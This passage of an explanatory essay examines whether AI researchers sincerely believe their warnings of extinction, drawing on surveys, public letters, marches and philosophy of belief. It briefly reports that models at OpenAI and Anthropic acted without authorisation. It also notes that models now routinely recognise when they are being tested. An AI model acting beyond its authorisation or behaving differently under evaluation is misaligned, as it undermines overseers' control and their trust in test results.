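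Carlsmith accepts a limited version of the race argument. He thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else might build it, and that the proper remedy is to make sure nobody does until people understand far better how to do it safely. He does not think Anthropic should shut down alone. He points out that some competitors intend to go ahead whatever anyone else does, so a company that holds back cannot count on all the others to reason the same way and hold back too. He can imagine a time when Anthropic should drop out regardless of what others do, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

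Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky suspect that the race is often an excuse. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they observe that engineers now say China will build superintelligence if they don't, although this was not the reason people gave when OpenAI began. They argue that someone who thought both outcomes were horrible would at least bring up the idea of a treaty.

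That is a fair test, and some people at the companies now partly meet it. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. Marks signed the July letter on slowing down and says many of his colleagues "desperately want" to slow down. According to Nolan, OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without authorisation. Companies can therefore pause for a while and still compete, though OpenAI began training a much more powerful model on 28 August.

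Wanting a slowdown that everyone must join is easier than slowing down first. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, criticises Dario Amodei for essentially committing Anthropic to racing because others will go ahead regardless. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, whom Willison quoted in June 2026, proposed that the leading company act alone by letting everyone else use its best model but not using that model for its own frontier research. Howard, who opposes slowing down, said this would by definition stop the frontier from advancing, but a rival could use the model to build a better one. He is right, though, that Anthropic uses its best model for frontier research, which is easier to reconcile with wanting to win than with wanting everyone to slow down.

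### "Only people with access can make it safe"

Anthropic argued in 2023 that safety researchers need the most advanced models. Many of its most serious worries concern systems close to human ability, which researchers cannot study until they have one. Some safety techniques work only on large models, and methods that succeed at one scale may fail at another. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects compelling evidence of this to come only from testing them. An explainer that NDTV carried in September 2026 compares the problem to space flight, where engineers can study a spacecraft's safety on the ground but cannot really test it without going to space.

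This is a good argument for letting safety researchers use frontier models, but a weaker one for building them, because outside inspectors could test the same models if companies or governments gave them access. A company that has to stay near the frontier to study it must keep building more capable models, which helps advance the frontier.

Anthropic wrote that it must try not to speed up the release of dangerous technology, and it used the first version of Claude, trained in spring 2022, for safety research before offering it to the public. Carlsmith thinks the company's past restraint shows that it was genuinely reluctant to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. He also says there is some evidence that early investors thought Anthropic had committed not to advance it, a commitment that its current policy would contradict.

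Access also helps less with superintelligence than with today's models. Engineers usually make a technology safe by building it, watching it fail and correcting the fault, but nobody could correct a failure that had already put AI in control. Companies hope to avoid this problem by having AI do much of the research. Under the rough plan Marks describes, each generation of AI should be able to align its successors better than people can align current models. Carlsmith thinks something like this might work, but that humanity should be trying extremely hard not to stake everyone's life on it.

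The access argument is at least consistent with fear of extinction, since the more dangerous someone thinks AI is, the more they should value research on making it safe. It is a much weaker defense of people whose job is only to make models more capable.

### "The benefits outweigh the risk"

Amodei has promised a world without poverty or disease. Goedecke writes that some researchers go further and believe humanity needs superintelligent AI to survive in the long run. A person who sees a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of something like paradise can build AI without inconsistency, just as a patient can choose a dangerous operation. But unlike the patient, AI developers are also risking the lives of eight billion other people. NDTV's explainer therefore says the decision deserves a more democratic process.

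Carlsmith, who also expects great benefits, does not think they currently justify the risk. He suspects this is true even for someone entirely selfish, who would probably do better to wait a few years while more is learned about safety. The relevant comparison is between having superintelligence soon and having it later. About 60 million people die each year, which is a little under 1% of those alive. If superintelligence would prevent all those deaths when it went well, a year's delay that lowered the chance of extinction by about one percentage point would save more of the people now alive than would die because of it. Anyone who also cares about future generations should accept a delay for a much smaller reduction in risk.

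Bridge engineers generally aim for a chance of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years, according to Soares and Yudkowsky. A 10% risk from AI is ten thousand times higher, and everyone could die, not only the people on one bridge. Soares and Yudkowsky think AI researchers have got used to such numbers. Anaesthetists similarly accepted between 1 and 10 deaths per 10,000 procedures for more than two decades, a rate that compared well with the rest of medicine. Simple monitoring standards then cut it a hundredfold.

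A few people would accept human extinction. Soares and Yudkowsky quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who asked whether it would be "so bad" if AI killed us all, since humans need not be the final form of intelligent life. Someone with that view can consistently help to build AI, though most people would still want to stop them.

### "The company gives us influence"

Anthropic says commercial success lets it do frontier research and have more effect on policy and industry norms. In June 2026 Amodei listed some of the policies that it and other safety advocates had supported, including transparency laws and export controls on chips, and wrote that these were "not enough" but had felt like all that was possible. Carlsmith adds that a warning about AI may be more credible when it comes from a leading developer. He thinks he might have pushed harder than Anthropic for regulation,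 and he is wary of counting on the company to do anything that would cripple it commercially. This is a serious limit on Anthropic's influence, because an effective slowdown might cripple its business. In September, Nolan reported that Anthropic was preparing to list its shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

A board seat can also give someone influence. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined its nonprofit board in the same week that Coxon resigned, according to Axios. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a catastrophe from AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly if the company acted as the situation required.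 He sits on the Safety and Security Committee, which has formal authority to halt the release of a model.

His decision divided other people in AI safety. One commenter, also formerly affiliated with OpenAI, argued that AI companies had "captured" the field and that Christiano was in effect giving up the freedom to speak honestly about them. Another thought it unethical to do technical work for OpenAI, because the company would use it to make more capable models, but found the board seat defensible. That commenter also asked whether Christiano would blow the whistle if necessary. Christiano then confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard departure agreement, which restricted criticism of the company, and had never disclosed this publicly. A third pointed out that controlling releases does little to reduce the dangers of training a model and using it internally. These objections are reasons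 to doubt that Christiano will succeed, but not that he believes his own risk estimates. An overseer does little to speed up AI development, so his position is easier to reconcile with his fears than an engineer's.

### Money, status and other motives

Researchers may also believe in the danger and have no good reason for helping to build AI. Soares and Yudkowsky first offer a cynical explanation. An OpenAI researcher may think the company will destroy the world with or without them, and that Google would do it if OpenAI shut down. By staying, the researcher at least gets a six- or seven-figure salary and the respect of important people in the meantime. Elon Musk, who had warned that AI was "far more dangerous than nukes", said in 2025 that AI development was happening whether he took part or not, and that he would "rather be a participant" than a spectator.

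Soares and Yudkowsky think this explanation contains some truth but makes people sound too calculating. They give more weight to familiar failings such as optimism and attachment to an exciting idea. Enthusiasm for their work has often led inventors to their deaths. Max Valier, a pioneer of rocket-powered cars and planes, died in 1930 when an experimental rocket engine exploded. Soares and Yudkowsky also suspect that some executives never deeply believed the warnings they gave, which, unlike the other explanations, puts the belief itself in doubt.

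Pay gives people a reason to persuade themselves that their work is safe. Carlsmith planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose their value, but he admitted that some risk of bias remained. A commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why someone whose work might reveal that a model was unsafe would take shares at all. But money does not explain everyone's conduct. Coxon gave up his unvested shares in Anthropic, and Christiano says he owns none in OpenAI.

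The defence that one person changes nothing is hard to combine with the others. A safety researcher who says their work matters cannot also dismiss their contribution to the race as too small to count, unless they can explain why their effect on safety is larger. They might say that companies can easily replace an engineer but not a good safety researcher. Someone who works on capabilities cannot say this, and if they are easy to replace, they give up little influence by leaving.

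Others hope that superintelligence will cure ageing in time to save them. A person who cares only about their own life might think a chance of living for centuries is worth a moderate risk of dying with everyone else. Michael Dickens, who reviewed the research on protest, has heard this motive from some people and finds it appalling. He suspects that most who hold it keep it secret and give a nobler reason in public. People with this motive believe in the danger, and may most deserve the charge of gambling with other people's lives.

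Dickens distrusts conclusions that suit the people who reach them. Many AI safety researchers have a background in machine learning and enjoy it, and they often decide that more machine learning research is the best way to make AI safe. A pause would take that work away, so he wonders whether they oppose it for ethical reasons or to protect their careers. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind replied that many colleagues had entered the field because arguments about AI risk convinced them, and that people who just wanted enjoyable work in machine learning could find it elsewhere.

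Dickens's suspicion gives a listener more reason to doubt a researcher's belief that their job makes the world safer than to doubt their estimate of the risk. That belief is convenient for the researcher, while thinking that their employer may kill everyone is much less so. Safety researchers do owe their jobs to that fear, but a p(doom) of 1% would justify the same jobs and be far less embarrassing.

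An Anthropic employee who works on capabilities has argued that critics should object to particular acts, such as breaking a commitment or making a cowardly statement to please others, rather than condemn people for a job title alone. The employee believes most staff at AI companies are either decent people with a vague story about doing good or principled people trying their best. The employee thinks the work reduces existential risk overall, but sees about a 25% chance that it is a horrible mistake. Others replied that people who help to build a doomsday machine bear some responsibility even if they did not know what it was.

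Part of the employee's argument is that most staff think their work is less harmful than critics do. Hubinger cannot use that excuse, because he has put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. Someone with his views can claim to be fighting the danger only if they think their job makes extinction less likely.

### When does staying reduce the risk?

Suppose a safety worker's research lowers the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, from 10% to 9.99%, but the same job helps the company compete, which speeds up the race to build AI. If this adds 0.005 points to the risk, the worker still lowers it by 0.005 points overall. With eight billion people alive, that saves an expected 400,000 lives, so someone who believes in the danger and wants to reduce it can consistently stay. If the job instead adds 0.02 points, the worker raises the risk by 0.01 points overall, which causes an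 expected 800,000 deaths, and someone who knew this and wanted to reduce the danger would leave.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, once put the chance of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Someone that unsure of the total risk cannot detect a change in its second decimal place. People who agree on a p(doom) of 10% can therefore sincerely disagree about whether to work at Anthropic.

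The choice can be consistent with the worker's own estimate of the job's effect and still do harm if that estimate is wrong. A worker who thinks the job adds 0.005 points of risk, when it really adds 0.02, is doing harm without being insincere. If they reached the lower figure through wishful thinking, they deserve some blame for that, but they still believe in the risk.

The calculation changes if the company would replace anyone who left, as NDTV's explainer expects. A replacement might speed up the race just as much but do only half as much for safety. The worker's leaving would then raise the risk by 0.005 points, even if the job adds 0.02 points. The worker's other options matter too. If they could lower the risk by 0.02 points at an independent institute, they should go there, even if their present job does some good. Carlsmith says much of his uncertainty about joining Anthropic was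 about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere.

Some people would refuse such a job whatever the calculation showed, because they think it wrong to join a project that might kill everyone. Carlsmith acknowledges that working for a harmful institution might be wrong even if one did more good than harm there. His intuition is that working at AI companies is right for at least some of the safety researchers he knows there, including Hubinger. Someone with a stricter moral rule could agree with Carlsmith's estimate of every risk and still think he should not have gone to work at one.

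People can also each act consistently and still produce a terrible result together, which is the trap Stanciuc described. Every employee may sincerely believe that leaving would make things worse. An outsider can believe all of them and still want a government to stop the race.

One way to test a researcher's sincerity is to ask what would make them resign. Before he started at Anthropic, Carlsmith said that being kept from writing in public as much as he wanted would be a strong reason to leave, and that if he decided the job was a mistake, he hoped to admit it and resign. Others can check his later conduct against these statements.

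## What is belief in belief, and does it describe researchers who warn of extinction?

In *Breaking the Spell* (2006), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described people who do not expect the world to be as their religion teaches, but who profess and defend the religion because they think it is good to believe. He called this belief in belief. Critics who doubt AI researchers' sincerity usually overlook this possibility and assume that a speaker either believes the warning or is lying. Matt Ball's comparison of AI forecasters with religious believers is most plausible as a claim about belief in belief, because people in this condition deceive themselves at least as much as they deceive others.

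### The dragon in the garage

Dennett noticed that when a claim is hard to believe, it is often much easier to believe that one ought to believe it. According to Skeptic's summary of the book, this habit has made it harder to consider rationally whether God exists. People discuss whether faith does good instead. In a 2007 interview, which *Quote of the Day* (2008) reproduces in part, Dennett argued that if believing in God commits someone only to the view that such belief would be good, an atheist could hold the same creed.

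Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the idea in *Belief in Belief* (2007), years before he became famous for predicting human extinction. He borrowed a story from the astronomer Carl Sagan about a man who says there is a dragon in his garage. Visitors ask to see it, and he says it is invisible. They offer to listen for its breathing, and he says it is inaudible. They suggest throwing flour into the air to show its outline, and he replies at once that flour passes through it.

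Sagan's moral was that bad hypotheses need constant excuses. Yudkowsky noticed that the man who claims to have a dragon in his garage knows in advance which results he will have to explain away. He must therefore have, somewhere in his mind, an accurate picture of a garage with no dragon. He may think he believes in the dragon, but he expects to see, hear and measure what anyone would in an ordinary garage.

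Yudkowsky thought Dennett had oversimplified the psychology. He argued that hardly anyone thinks the words "I don't believe this, but I ought to", because a person who considers belief a virtue would be admitting a fault. The man may instead flinch from the thought of public ridicule, or of no longer being the person who discovered a dragon. Yudkowsky also allowed that someone can believe a thing and value believing it. Such a person will make predictions that could fail, and may even give up the belief if they do.

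One way to test whether people believe something is therefore to ask what they expect to observe and notice whether they start making excuses before anyone has looked.

### Testing a forecast of extinction

The test is hard to apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to check the result. Savings and bets can also reveal expectations, but they have the same weakness. Even dated forecasts can be hard to check. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) quotes Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the risk of extinction at about 50% but gave no deadline in the statement. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If everyone is still alive in late 2029, that won't contradict Irving's forecast, and Williams will be able to cite any regulation that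 governments have introduced.

A more useful question is what a believer expects to see on the way to catastrophe. Coxon said that models recognising when someone was testing them had once seemed like science fiction and had become routine, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. People who predicted this behaviour years ago risked being wrong. The man with the dragon never took that risk, and neither did people who only cite the behaviour now as confirmation of what they always thought.

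Evan Hubinger's statement that present models pose little risk follows from his theory. He fears superintelligence, and a system that falls well short of it should not be able to wipe out humanity. Critics may hear the statement as an excuse like the dragon-owner's, since it explains why AI has not killed everyone yet. But the dragon-owner called his dragon inaudible when somebody offered to listen for it, though nothing he had said about dragons implied this.

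Hubinger's view would look more like the dragon if he kept finding new reasons why each more capable generation of AI was harmless but the next would be deadly. Coxon has less room to do this because he gave a date. He told the Wall Street Journal that things "could be out of control already" by the end of 2027, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. Because he said "could", he would not be proved wrong if 2028 began with no sign of this, but listeners could ask whether he had lowered his estimate.

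### Three other explanations

People can say one thing and do another without having belief in belief. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that believing something means having a cluster of dispositions, such as saying it, acting on it and being surprised if it turns out to be false. *In-Between Believing* (2001) argues that when someone has only some of these dispositions, it can be wrong to say either that they believe the thing or that they don't. His later example is Juliet, a professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent but is repeatedly surprised when a black student says something clever. Schwitzgebel thinks there need be no further fact about what Juliet "really" believes.

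An AI researcher could be in a similar position. Suppose she chose her career because of the risk and argues for a p(doom) of 10%, but never feels afraid and talks happily about her future grandchildren. The question of whether she believes the warning may have no yes-or-no answer, even if a critic insists on one.

In *Alief and Belief* (2008), Tamar Gendler coined the word "alief" for an automatic response to how things seem, including the feelings and urges that come with it. Her best-known example is a glass walkway high above the Grand Canyon. Tourists believe the glass will hold them, or they would not step onto it, but many tremble as if they were about to fall. AI researchers may have the opposite problem. They may believe they are in danger but not feel it, because they spend their days in a pleasant office with software that corrects their code.

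Weakness of will is the oldest explanation, and philosophers since Aristotle have argued about how it is possible. A weak-willed person judges that one action would be best but does something else. An employee might be sure that she should tell her manager to stop a project, but put it off every Friday for a year. Nothing is wrong with her expectations or her judgement, and she would probably admit that she is behaving badly.

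| Explanation | What the person expects | What might change their conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in belief | No catastrophe | Losing the approval that comes with professing the belief |
| In-between belief | Different things in different settings | Moving to a different setting |
| Alief | A real chance of catastrophe, without feeling it | A vivid event, even if their estimate stays the same |
| Weakness of will | A real chance of catastrophe, which they think they should act on | An easier way to act, such as a letter their friends have signed |

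How much weight listeners should give a researcher's forecast depends on which explanation is right. A weak-willed researcher, or one who cannot feel the danger, is still forecasting honestly, and the forecast deserves as much weight as that of a braver person with the same knowledge. If the researcher only believes in belief, the stated p(doom) does not describe what they expect, so it deserves much less weight.

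### What people say in public and in private

People who believe in belief gain approval or a flattering picture of themselves by professing the belief. They should therefore sound most certain in front of people who admire it, and be less convinced of it when nobody is watching. People who hide an unpopular view instead sound calm in public and admit their fear to friends.

Coxon reported the second pattern when he said that executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private. According to International Business Times, he also told WIRED that he had heard colleagues at Anthropic use the phrases "endgame" and "crunch time." If researchers were performing alarm to impress investors or customers, they should sound calmer in private than in public.

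This is one man's account, and Coxon had spent only four months at Anthropic. He named none of the people who toned down their words, so nobody can compare what they said in the two settings. Colleagues may also have shared their worst fears with him because they could see he was worried, while those who felt calm had no reason to raise the subject.

Hubinger, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton supported him, which makes it unlikely that he invented the mood at Anthropic. But their support is weaker evidence that executives hide their fear from journalists, because all three are safety researchers at the same company and they mainly confirmed that people there are afraid.

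Coxon thought that many people at OpenAI, by contrast, had not absorbed the stakes. Those people might have only belief in belief, or they might accept the argument without feeling its force, or they might have hardly thought about it. So even if his testimony is true, it does not show that everyone who builds AI really believes in the risk.

Colleagues are an audience too, even in a private conversation. If everyone at Anthropic talks about crunch time, a new employee may pick up the phrase to belong, and may repeat it at lunch as readily as on stage. In Yudkowsky's account, people who believe in belief also hide this from themselves, and would sincerely deny it to a close friend. Coxon's report is therefore good evidence that the warnings are not marketing, but much weaker evidence against belief in belief shared by a whole workplace.

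### Who rewards a warning of doom?

Whether someone benefits from professing a high p(doom) depends on their peers. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57, but safety researchers averaged 1.57. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship. Still, someone in such a group who thought the risk was exaggerated would clearly stand out, and might worry about losing invitations, grants and friendships.

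Audiences' views can be even further from the average researcher's. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people surveyed before an event at Harvard gave a median estimate of between 40% and 60% for the chance that AI causes extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. The median AI researcher had answered 5% to almost the same question in 2023. The gap shows that a speaker who said 5% would sound complacent to some audiences. It does not show that anybody was exaggerating, because the audience had chosen to attend and AI had advanced a great deal between the two surveys.

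Elsewhere, researchers have an incentive not to voice a belief in extinction risk. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked 671 AI researchers in 2023 how far people's concerns about future risks came from misunderstanding AI research. Of these, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". A computer scientist who talks about extinction among such colleagues risks looking ignorant or attention-seeking.

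People at frontier companies can both gain and lose by warning of extinction. Saying that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful, and since September 2026 such warnings have also been able to attract an enormous audience. But Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no alignment plan could have put off investors before the company's stock-market listing.

Belief in belief is therefore most plausible in a young member of the safety community whose friends all quote high probabilities of extinction and who has never worked through the arguments. It doesn't explain well why a professor would start warning about AI when most of the department found the idea silly. Geoffrey Hinton had already built his career and reputation in mainstream AI research, so he had little need of the safety community's approval.

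Social rewards do not settle whether even the young member's belief is genuine. People who fear AI are more likely to join the safety community, so members' high estimates of the risk may be why they joined rather than a result of joining. Someone can also believe a true thing because the people around them do, as most people believe that the Earth goes round the Sun.

### The researchers who say 5% and carry on

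Most machine-learning researchers do not belong to the safety community and have never issued a public warning. When surveyed about extinction, however, many give a substantial p(doom). In 2022, AI Impacts, which Katja Grace leads, surveyed 738 researchers who had published at either of two leading conferences. In October 2023, it surveyed 2,778 from six conferences and journals.

| Question | Median, 2022 | Median, 2023 | Gave at least 10%, 2023 |
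|---|---|---|---|
| If AI comes to outdo people at every task, will the long-run result be extremely bad, for example human extinction? | 5% | 5% | 38% |
| Will advances in AI cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 5% | 5% | 47% |
| Will human inability to control AI cause such an outcome? | 10% | 10% | 51% |
| Will advances in AI cause such an outcome within 100 years? | No such question | 5% | 41% |

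The median for the first question was also 5% in 2016. The average fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share of researchers who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and in October 2025 Grace said the results were coming soon.

Other groups of experts have given lower figures. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that Grace and colleagues cite, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, put it at 0.38%.

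A more recent panel of experts answered a related question in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports their median estimates of the chance that, by 2100, AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median was 2% if AI advances slowly until 2030, and 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. These estimates include catastrophes that most people would survive, so the same experts' estimates for extinction should be lower.

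### Are these numbers beliefs?

In the AI Impacts table, the median estimate for extinction from losing control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI in general. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so the first cannot be more likely than the second. No individual contradicted themselves, because AI Impacts put each version of the question to a different random group. As a group, though, researchers gave a higher number when the question suggested a particular way for things to go wrong.

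Their forecasts of AI progress vary even more with the wording. In 2023 the combined forecast gave AI an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about occupations instead of tasks, the date was 2116. The two sets of questions also differed in smaller ways, but if people had firm expectations about the future, this change in wording should not make their forecasts differ by almost seventy years.

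Members of the AI safety community have argued since the 2022 survey about what such answers mean. Some think the researchers do hold the belief but are failing to respond to it. If half of them see at least a 10% chance that their field ends in catastrophe, they are strangely calm. One explanation is that they confuse a cautious forecast with a cautious decision. Yudkowsky illustrated the difference in 2001 with the example of a toll bridge. A planner estimating revenue cautiously would assume half the expected traffic, while an engineer designing the bridge cautiously would assume ten times the expected traffic, mostly fifteen-ton trucks. Another explanation is that researchers are waiting for someone else to look worried first, like people who see smoke coming under a door and stay in their seats.

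Others reply that most machine-learning researchers hold no belief about extinction that a probability would describe. On this view, these researchers distrust long abstract arguments that lack direct evidence, and they do not seriously consider extinction. They will give a number if asked for one in a survey, but they do not use it to plan their work or their lives.

Findings in AI Impacts' *FAQ* give this reply some support. The survey asked researchers how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than people, and only about 10% called it a particular interest. The median risk estimate among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little" was 5%, the same as for everyone. Grace argues convincingly from this that people with a special fear of AI cannot have produced the result. But many of those who had thought so little about the subject probably made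 up their estimates on the spot.

Some respondents may even have meant a far smaller number. AI Impacts discusses an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which people first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. The participants were members of the public. In a comment on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee of the institute that ran the experiment argues that experts were probably less susceptible because most had already formed a view.

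Grace replies that someone who thinks the chance is one in a million would naturally write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many researchers gave much higher answers, and it would be strange if someone who wrote 50% had meant a chance near zero. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave estimates that were similar to other researchers' or slightly higher. So many of the answers probably reflect real expectations, but these are vague, and few researchers could defend choosing 5% rather than 2% or 15%.

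None of this looks like belief in belief. The man with the dragon tells his neighbours about it and defends his claim against every test. A researcher who types 5% into a form has no one to impress, does not defend the number and may soon forget it. Schwitzgebel's in-between belief better describes someone who assents to a risk when asked but has almost none of the other dispositions that normally go with believing in it.

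One result from Field is closer to Dennett's idea. About 77% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers "should be concerned about catastrophic risks", but 43% also agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both. The first statement is about what researchers ought to feel, so a person can endorse it without expecting anything bad to happen. Someone could consistently agree with both, though, since people can exaggerate a danger that still deserves attention.

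### Did the questions produce the alarm?

Some AI researchers think the AI Impacts survey created the worry it was meant to measure. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main professional association, declined to take part because he thought many questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He objected to questions in which people had to assume machines would one day outperform humans at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Others pointed out that AI Impacts has received money from funders associated with effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity.

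Dietterich's objection applies to the question about extremely bad outcomes, but the three questions about extinction included no such assumption, and their medians were as high or higher. Van Erven is right that the questions were vague, but the estimates were higher for the one that named a cause. Grace told Scientific American that it was worth knowing whether most AI researchers considered the risk a concern, and that she had written one of the best pieces arguing against it.

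A bigger worry is that only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 responded, and they may differ from those who didn't. But the invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress without mentioning risk, and respondents received about $50. Of those who answered any question, 95% reached the end, so few unworried people could have dropped out when extinction came up.

Researchers at University College London got very different results when they asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the loss of jobs. Only 3.4% mentioned existential risk, fewer than named hype, and another 4.0% mentioned the difficulty of aligning or controlling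 AI.

Karanam takes this as a corrective to media coverage of existential risk, and it does refute the idea that most AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction. It does not contradict the AI Impacts results. A researcher who thinks that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction some day, and that it is already spreading false information, can sensibly worry most about the false information. In the AI Impacts survey, too, 86% of respondents thought misinformation deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other listed danger. The London survey also had a response rate of only 4%, as Grace points out in defence of her own survey.

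### Should a 5% answer cause visible alarm?

Suppose a researcher sincerely believes her written estimate that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction within 100 years. Spread evenly, that is about one chance in 2,000 each year. Just under 1% of the people alive die every year, so AI would raise an average person's risk of dying in a given year by about 7%. People live with increases of that size without panicking, and someone who worries mainly about herself and her family has no strong reason to look frightened.

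The figure looks much worse to someone thinking about everybody. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 400 million lives, or four million a year for a century, not counting anyone who would have been born later. A person who took this seriously would want governments and companies to spend heavily on reducing the risk, even if she didn't feel anxious about it.

To some extent this is what the researchers wanted. In 2023, 70% thought society should prioritize AI safety research more than it did, up from 49% in 2016. After reading a short argument that advanced AI may do exactly what people ask for and not what they want, 54% called the problem very important or among the most important in the field. But they generally did not think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. When asked what speed of progress would make them most optimistic,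 35% chose a slower pace than the current one and 39% chose a faster one.

Researchers who think a danger is real but distant, and that other people can work on it, will sign few letters and join few marches. They may be wrong to be so relaxed, especially since they answered three years ago, when many of them expected human-level AI to be decades away. But their calm is consistent with their answers, so it gives critics no reason to think the 5% estimate was insincere.

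The same arithmetic is much less comforting for someone with Hubinger's views. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years is about 1% a year, which is higher than an average person's risk of dying from all other causes combined. Anyone who expects that has reason to fear for their own life as well as for humanity.

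## What have researchers who hold these views done?

Most researchers who fear extinction have done little or nothing about it, which is what people who raise the inaction objection assume of all of them. But a minority have signed public letters, marched, turned down well-paid jobs or resigned, and at least one was prepared to lose most of his family's wealth.

### Public letters

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement for AI experts and other public figures to sign. Signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all signed it, as Benton (2026) recalls in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*. The statement contained no policy or deadline, so signing it did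 not commit them to any action.

The employees of frontier companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they did not mention extinction. They said they feared that AI would soon automate AI research and that its abilities would then grow faster than people could understand or control.

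Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, praised this wording because people could sign without accepting any particular account of the danger. The signatories held different views, so a signature alone does not show which view someone holds. Dean Ball, who leads a strategy team at OpenAI, wrote that he did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for it. Leo Gao, a researcher at the same company, wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race".

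Reports give different totals of signatures because people kept signing the letter. Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* described it on the day it came out. By September, Nolan was reporting more than 1,300 and Scripps News nearly 1,400.

Signing the letter was probably safest for employees at Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed along with several other founders. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter within hours. Sam Altman did not sign, according to ARY News' *'AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare'* (2026), though he said in an interview released the same day that companies might have to slow down to let society catch up. Google responded only with a general statement about developing AI safely, so its employees had less reason to think signing would please their managers.

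### Marches

Stop the AI Race, a campaign led by the former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi, brought nearly 200 people to the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in March 2026. Trazzi called the march the biggest AI safety protest in American history. Researchers and former technology workers took part, according to Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself*.

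The campaign wants the head of every major AI company to promise to pause if all the others credibly do the same. This condition avoids the common objection that protest would hold back only the most careful companies. In January, a Bloomberg journalist asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, about a collective pause, and he answered "I think so".

A second march on 11 July drew about 400 people according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026), and "over 200" according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*. One of them was Aleesa Carbo, a student at Johns Hopkins University and a fellow of MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. She said she was worried companies were racing to deploy systems that even their makers do not fully understand. Other marchers were protesting rising rents, lost jobs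 or environmental damage, so a researcher's presence did not necessarily mean they feared extinction.

Turnout did not grow steadily. On 17 September, nine days after Coxon's thread, only dozens marched (Africanews, *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears*, 2026). They urged staff at OpenAI and Anthropic to quit and push for international limits. In October, activists gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters as part of a nationwide protest for a freeze on rapid AI development (KQED, *'Freeze AI Now'*, 2026).

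These reports mention researchers but give no number for them. The larger estimate of the July march put the crowd at 400. If all of them had worked for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, they would have been about 1.5% of those companies' staff. The true share must have been far smaller, since the crowd included many students and other residents.

### Savings, children and bets

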